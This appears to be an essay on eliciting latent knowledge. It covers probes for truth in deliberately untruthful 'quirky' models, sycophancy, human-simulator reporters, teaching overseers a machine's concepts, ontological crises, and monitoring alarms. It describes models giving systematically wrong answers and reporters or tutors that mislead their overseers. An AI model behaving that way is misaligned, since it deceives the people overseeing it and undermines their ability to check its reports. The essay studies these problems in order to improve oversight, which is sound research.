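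In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They trained probes to read the correct answer from the activations, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true case ranks above a randomly chosen false one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). When the model was giving Bob wrong answers, the best method recovered 89 per cent of the gap in this score between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75 per cent on questions harder than those used to train the probes. A separate method, which flags unusual activity in the network, detected the untruthful answers with a score of 0.95. The Alignment Research Center had already turned to this kind of approach in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

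*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to report whether one of their earlier answers was true, and this made them more honest about other things. It then repeated the training with exam questions that the model always got wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Most of the improvement disappeared when the reports matched the facts but not the model's beliefs, and much of it returned when they matched the model's beliefs but not the facts. So the training seems to have used something like the model's own beliefs, which is what a direct translator should report. But the experiment only distinguished the model's beliefs from the facts, not from the beliefs of a human judge, who might well have made the same mistakes.

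*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) used a game in which a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should tell it truthfully to an ally but tell a rival the opposite. With allies, the true bit and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe trained only on conversations with allies could be tracking either. When tested on rivals, such a probe scored 0.006, meaning it ranked almost every case backwards. It had evidently tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, not the truth.

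A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the truth was still in the activations. But that probe's training data included rival conversations labelled with the true bit, which for the vault's owner would be like having the fourth row of the table in the training data. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may only have found a copy of it. Two other models had learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and for these models, probes trained only on conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969. The same labels can therefore produce quite different reporters, depending on the model.

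The difference between truth and what a listener wants to hear is closer to the original problem. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any of five types of truth worked well on the other four, but failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes trained on all the domains together did well everywhere, so a common direction can be found with examples of every kind. The failure was worse in models trained as chatbots than in models trained only to predict text. If training a model to please people separates flattery from other falsehoods in its activations, a reporter trained on easy facts may not recognise the flattery.

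*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains theoretically how a weak teacher can bring out what a stronger model has already learned. It assumes that the strong model learned the relevant features before the teacher began training it, which is plausible for facts that people write about but much less plausible for p and q.

### Does it help that a model has learned our language?

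A language model has been trained on millions of sentences about diamonds, including many about fake ones, so its concept of a diamond doesn't depend on a few thousand labelled videos. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by proposing a system that learns from data that distinguish "someone claimed that X" from "X". When the system is given a claim someone made, it has to consider the truth of the claim as a possible explanation for why they made it. One fact can explain what a hundred witnesses say, so a model that looks for compact explanations should come to rely on facts. One could then ask it whether the diamond is in the room, rather than whether a viewer would say so.

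This addresses the human simulator directly, because the two questions now have different forms. It works only if the factual form keeps its meaning in areas where the data are almost all claims. Bengio and colleagues expect it to, since people build new sentences from familiar parts, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments must check. Friedl and colleagues write that their results also apply to such a system. Bengio and colleagues could answer that a search for compact explanations would favor one of the two reporters, but it would favor the truthful one only if the true explanation is the more compact one.

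An easier approach is to tell the model how good its judges are. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on evaluations labelled by quality, from poor to good, and then asking for the answer an ideal evaluator would approve. But when the model extrapolates from careless to careful evaluators, it may arrive at either the truth or the opinion of a perfectly attentive person who watches the video and sees a diamond.

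Reporters that read activations and answer in English already exist. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They could extract some facts that the other model had learned in training and that appeared nowhere in the text. However, *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such descriptions often reflect the describing model's knowledge of the world rather than the other model's. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared one of these oracles with a verbalizer of the kind Anthropic developed. Given the same activations, the two produced descriptions that shared only a minority of their concepts. They may have picked out different true things, but a reader with only one description couldn't tell.

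Bengio and colleagues concede that their design doesn't fully solve ELK, because a network may have beliefs in a form that its sentences can't express. They argue that their safety guarantees don't need a full solution, since a system would have to mislead people in a coordinated way over many questions to do serious harm, and their training gives it no reason to. But the owner of the diamond could still lose it because of a single wrong answer about p and q.

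## Would teaching people the machine's concepts solve ontology identification?

The owner of the diamond could learn what p and q are and check them herself instead of relying on a reporter. She would then be like Ann after borrowing the magnet. She wouldn't have to wonder whether a reporter was translating the predictor's variables or repeating what she would have believed anyway.

### Translating or teaching

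A machine makes its plans in one vocabulary, and people state their wishes in another. Suppose a function U_human gives a value to every situation as people describe it. The machine needs a function that does the same for situations as its own model describes them. There are two ways to get one:

- Translate: U_machine(s) = U_human(τ(s)), where τ turns the machine's description s into a human one
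- Teach: a person learns to understand s and judges it directly, so nobody has to write down τ

Training on human answers may produce a human simulator, which is a bad τ, instead of a direct translator, which is a good one. Teaching people the machine's concepts avoids this risk, because an owner who understands p and q can reject a plan that leads to p = 0 and q = 1, no matter how good the video looks.

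A reporter also answers only the questions people think to ask. Someone who could follow the predictor's own variables might notice that q had changed overnight and ask why, before anybody suspected a theft. And if Kuhn is right that some concepts have no translation, no τ will work for plans that depend on those concepts, and people can judge those plans only by learning the concepts.

Even one or two people who learned the machine's concepts would be useful, because they could check a reporter's answers against their own in cases that ordinary viewers get wrong.

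### Five hundred years of lessons

Suppose it takes an hour to teach one concept, and the machine has a million concepts that matter. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so one person would need 500 years.

Both figures are invented. Nobody knows how to count a network's concepts, and an hour may be far too little to learn one. After a year of studying weight, four in ten of TERC's pupils still didn't say that a speck of clay both takes up space and weighs something.

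Five hundred people could finish in a year if each learned 2,000 concepts. But a plan may involve several concepts. If it involves three, and the organisers assign concepts at random, the chance that the same person knows all three is about 1 in 250,000. Giving related concepts to the same person would make this much more likely, but somebody would have to know which ones are related before anyone had learned them. Retraining the machine could also make some lessons out of date.

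Teaching only the concepts that a particular plan requires would take far less time. Twenty concepts would take half a week, but someone would first have to identify which 20 the plan requires, and the easiest way to do that is to ask the machine.

### When the machine picks the examples

Suppose the predictor taught the vault's owner with examples and quizzes, like the chess tutor that Kim and colleagues imagine, but used only the three situations in which the video is accurate. She would learn that the diamond is missing when p is 1 and q is 0, and she would pass every quiz. But when a plan led to p = 0 and q = 1, she would wrongly say that the diamond was safe. She would have the same distorted concept as a bad reporter, and she would probably be more confident in it than before the lessons.

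This can happen without any deception. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is happening in a country that is rarely in the news. The AI hasn't learned that this matters to people, so it doesn't show pictures of it, and the person ranks that world as highly as the others. If some pictures show news broadcasts of mass graves, the person ranks those worlds low, and the AI may conclude that people want such things kept out of the news.

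If the tutor picks the test cases, even 300,000 of them may not expose a learner's mistake, so the obvious precaution is for someone else to set the test. If the examiners can compute the machine's judgement of any case, as in the prediction test that Kim and colleagues propose, they can find the right answers without relying on the tutor. Suppose a learner's distorted concept gives the wrong answer in 1 per cent of cases. If the examiners draw 300 cases at random, the chance that at least one exposes her mistake is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

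Random cases offer little protection against a theft that happens once in a million. To catch one, the examiners would have to search for inputs that make p equal 0 and q equal 1. They can do this only if they have located p and q in the network, but they don't need to know what the variables mean.

Another kind of exam tests people against the world instead of the machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the strongest test of a machine's teaching is whether scientists can afterwards solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that they couldn't before. This is Michie's standard applied to research, and a tutor can't pass it by being persuasive, because experiments show whether the scientists are right. The test is less reassuring for the owner of a vault, because a tutor could teach her many true and useful things about transistors but leave out the one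 that would have revealed a plan.

### Caring about ghosts

Suppose the lessons go well and the owner can read p and q as easily as a clock. She cares about her diamond, not p or q, so she also has to know that the diamond is in the room exactly when p and q are equal. She still needs to translate the machine's concepts into her own, even if she can now do it in her head.

Wentworth explains why this last step can be hard. People's values are about things such as trees, cars and other people, which they infer from what they see and hear. In statistical terms, these things are latent variables in a person's model of the world. People also care about the real state of these things, not their own estimate of it. For example, a woman may want a friend who vanished ten years ago to be happy, even though she may never find out whether he is.

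But some of the things in a person's model may not exist. Someone might want ghosts to be happy, rather than just wanting to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person. The pointers problem is to find out which things in the world, if any, the variables in a person's model correspond to, and what "correspond" means here.

If an AI tries to help a person by planning with her model, its predictions will be as bad as hers, but if it plans with its own model, the things she values may not be defined in it.

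People could try to avoid the problem by having the AI describe its possible actions and then ranking them. Wentworth lists three ways this can go wrong. People can't work out all the consequences of an action. Their model of the world may predict the consequences wrongly. Or the action may not fit into their model at all, as genetic engineering would not have fitted into a medieval scholar's. Teaching is a good remedy for the last problem and may help with wrong predictions, but it doesn't let people work out consequences further ahead.

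Wentworth doesn't think every case is as bad as ghosts. Trees form a pattern that repeats all over the earth, so you can learn something about one tree by looking at another. A very different mind could notice this too. His later theorem with Lorell makes the point precise for a few kinds of concept. *A Test Suite for Concepts* criticises work on the theorem for repeatedly using gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins as examples, and very rarely friendship, loyalty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubts that even "chair" would pass, since rocking chairs and aeroplane seats have little in common except that one person can sit on them. Someone with no interest in sitting would have little reason to group them together.

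### A corridor with five places

The same problem can arise when machines learn. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc describes an agent that models the world using only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then switches to quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. The agent has to carry its goal over to the new model before it can plan.

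One could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which exist in every model. De Blanc rejects this because people want the agent to change the world, not the readings.

His own method needs a map φ that turns each state of the new model into probabilities for states of the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states it might correspond to. To find φ, he also uses a second map, φ⁻¹, that goes from the old model to the new, and chooses the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

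- Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ describe where action x leads in the old and the new model, and A₀ and A₁ describe what the agent sees in each state. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero if they are the same. The sum is small if each model can stand in for the other in predicting both what actions do and what the agent will see.

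In De Blanc's example, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it finds out that the corridor has five places. A simple search, run ten times from random starting points, gave this as its best map:

| Place in the new model | Place in the old model | Value under the old goal |
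|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

So the agent goes to the new right end, as most people would expect. If the goal had instead been to stand at the old place 3, the same map would make place 4 worth 1 and place 3 about one half, so the agent would go to place 4. That would be correct if its owner wanted it one step from the right end, perhaps to guard a door there. But if she wanted it two steps from the left end, perhaps to water a plant there, it should go to place 3. Both descriptions fitted the old corridor, and the map depends only on the structure of the two models, which doesn't include her reasons.

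De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and it takes too much computation for large ones. For the agent with the temperature goal, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem implies that temperature should carry over, at least approximately, if the new physics still predicts and explains what distant chunks of gas have in common. The agent can then keep its goal even though the new physics doesn't include the atoms that the goal was defined by. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use variables like temperature to make their concepts compatible with theories that nobody has thought of yet.

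### Error or growth?

De Blanc points out that people have ontological crises too, and suggests finding out how they resolve them. Someone who learned the machine's concepts would go through such a crisis on purpose, and might want different things afterward.

Sometimes such a change is clearly for the better. A nurse who believes that bad smells cause disease wants her ward to smell fresh. When she learns about germs, she cares less about the smell and more about washing hands. She wanted her patients to live all along, and now she knows more about how to keep them alive.

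Other cases have no such obvious answer. Suppose a woman does almost everything to make her ancestors happy, and then comes to believe that the dead can't be happy or sad. She might give up her old way of life, keep it for other reasons, go on honouring her ancestors in a more abstract sense, or drop only the parts she has no other reason to keep. The new fact doesn't settle which she should choose. An AI that resolved the crisis for her, using a map like De Blanc's, would be making a decision that is hers to make.

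Lessons in a machine's concepts could change people in a worse way. City planners might correctly learn to sort journeys by some quantity that a traffic system uses, become good at predicting it, and after a few years want it to be high, having forgotten what they wanted it for. The quantity might even improve if old people stopped going out because the crossings felt dangerous.

A change of values looks like an error if the person would take it back after learning that one of her beliefs was false, or if it depends on which examples her teacher used. Teaching two groups the same concept with different examples could test for this dependence. If both groups predict the machine's judgements equally well but disagree about what is worth wanting, the lessons have influenced their values as well as teaching them the concept. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the lessons only taught the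 concept, because both sets of examples might push people's values the same way.

The finding that people keep their old concepts after learning new ones is somewhat reassuring. Science professors, for example, still hesitate over whether coats produce heat. So a planner who has learned the machine's way of sorting journeys can probably still ask, in her old vocabulary, who isn't travelling.

### When feedback is enough

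Sometimes people can settle what a machine should aim for without learning its concepts. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, work out when. They assume that a person judges behaviour by certain features. She multiplies how strongly each feature is present by how much she likes it, and adds up the results. In one of their examples, a child rates four stories:

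| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear plot | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The only likes that fit stories B and D are 2 for a non-linear plot and −1 for a moral lesson (2 − 1 = 1 and 6 − 2 = 4). The other two ratings then give −2 for rule-breaking and 1 for scariness. With these four numbers, one can predict the child's rating of any other story with these features.

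People also overlook things. Suppose a reviewer rates computer programs and never notices a security hole. Her ratings are then consistent with any value for security holes, including a positive one, and a system trained on them might learn to add more. Noticing even one hole helps. Say she gives 5 to a program that looks clean and −2 to a similar one where she spots a hole, so a hole lowers her rating by 7 points. If the developers know that the first program also had a hole, which she missed, they can correct its rating to −2. Her mistake does no harm as long as somebody knows what she believed. In general, her feedback determines the goal if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has at some point believed she was seeing.

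In these examples, the features are the person's own, but a developer may have only the machine's. Lang and Forré therefore define a linear ontology translation, a table of weights Ψ that computes each human feature as a weighted sum of machine features:

- Ψ · m(x) = h(x), for every possible course of events x

Here m(x) lists the machine's features of x, and h(x) lists the person's. The same weights Ψ must also turn the developers' model of the person's beliefs, written in machine features, into her actual beliefs. If such a Ψ exists, any goal she might have is a weighted sum of machine features. The developers fit that sum to her feedback, using what she believed, and then apply it to what really happened. If the feedback covers enough combinations of machine features, they obtain the goal she intended. Nobody has to know Ψ, because the proof only requires that it exists.

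In the vault, no weighted sum of p and q indicates whether the diamond is there. If the predictor also computes r = p × q, then 1 − p − q + 2r indicates it, since this sum is 1 when p and q are equal and 0 when they aren't. So whether a linear translation exists depends on what the network has already computed. But the owner's correct answers aren't enough to find it. They cover three situations, which gives three equations for four weights, counting the constant. One weight is left undetermined, and the value for the fourth situation depends on it.

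It can help that the person's concepts are coarser than the machine's. In Lang and Forré's example, a two-by-two grid contains a hand and a button. The machine distinguishes all 16 arrangements. The person doesn't care which way round the scene is, so for her there are only three: the hand is on the button, beside it or diagonally opposite. She wants the hand to press the button, but she watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower.

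If the goal may depend on all 16 arrangements, her feedback doesn't determine it. Adding a reward for pressing in one arrangement and an equal penalty for pressing in its upside-down mirror image would produce a different goal that fits her feedback just as well. But if the developers know that orientation doesn't matter to her and that she only ever rewards pressing, her feedback determines the goal completely, even though the machine keeps its finer distinctions.

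The corresponding fact about the vault is that the two situations without a diamond are equally bad. That would supply the missing equation, but we can't identify those two situations unless we already know what p and q mean for the diamond.

Lang and Forré prove theorems but report no experiments. They assume that people's values are weighted sums, and their proposal requires a model of what the evaluator believes. To get one, they suggest telling a language model to think like a typical evaluator, or using a version from earlier in its training, which might have the same blind spots as people. They call this the most speculative part of the proposal. A human simulator would be useful for this step, even though it makes a bad reporter.

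### Whose concepts should govern?

If a machine judged outcomes in human concepts, people wouldn't have to learn the machine's concepts. It could still predict events in its own terms, as long as it translated the predictions into human concepts before judging them. It could also improve the human concepts, but only in ways that people would accept after thinking about them. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that two agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world where a translation must exist and attach their words to those parts, though they would still have to work out which words match which parts.

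The objection is that some human concepts may not cover how a machine treats people. A reader of *A Test Suite for Concepts* asks whether a person who sets out poisoned bait for ants is being dishonest. The bait deceives the ants, but we don't usually call setting it out dishonest, perhaps because we don't think of ourselves as communicating with ants. If honesty applies only between agents who deal with each other on similar terms, a machine far more capable than people could have exactly our concept of honesty and not apply it to us.

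Supporters of teaching can answer that nobody could spot such a gap without understanding how the machine represents the situation. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* argues that teaching should be a central objective for AI systems that do science, because people shouldn't have to accept discoveries on authority. But most people would still have to, because only a few have the time to learn the machine's concepts. Everyone else would depend on those few, much as the owner depends on her reporter. Training several of them separately and publishing their disagreements would help.

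Pierucci and colleagues hold that people can keep a machine safe by monitoring representations that nobody has interpreted yet. Lang and Forré's theorems give this view some support, because developers could rely on a translation without ever reading it. People trust smoke detectors without knowing any chemistry, but when one goes off, someone still has to check whether the cause is a fire or burnt toast. Similarly, if an alarm in the vault went off because q had changed, the guards would have to decide whether they were watching a theft or a new way of cleaning the diamond. They could stop every plan that set off the alarm, which would be safe but might rule out most of what they wanted the machine for.

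Alarms could also reduce the time needed for teaching. Nobody can learn a million concepts, but if most of the alarms involve p and q, the owner knows to spend her first two hours learning those.
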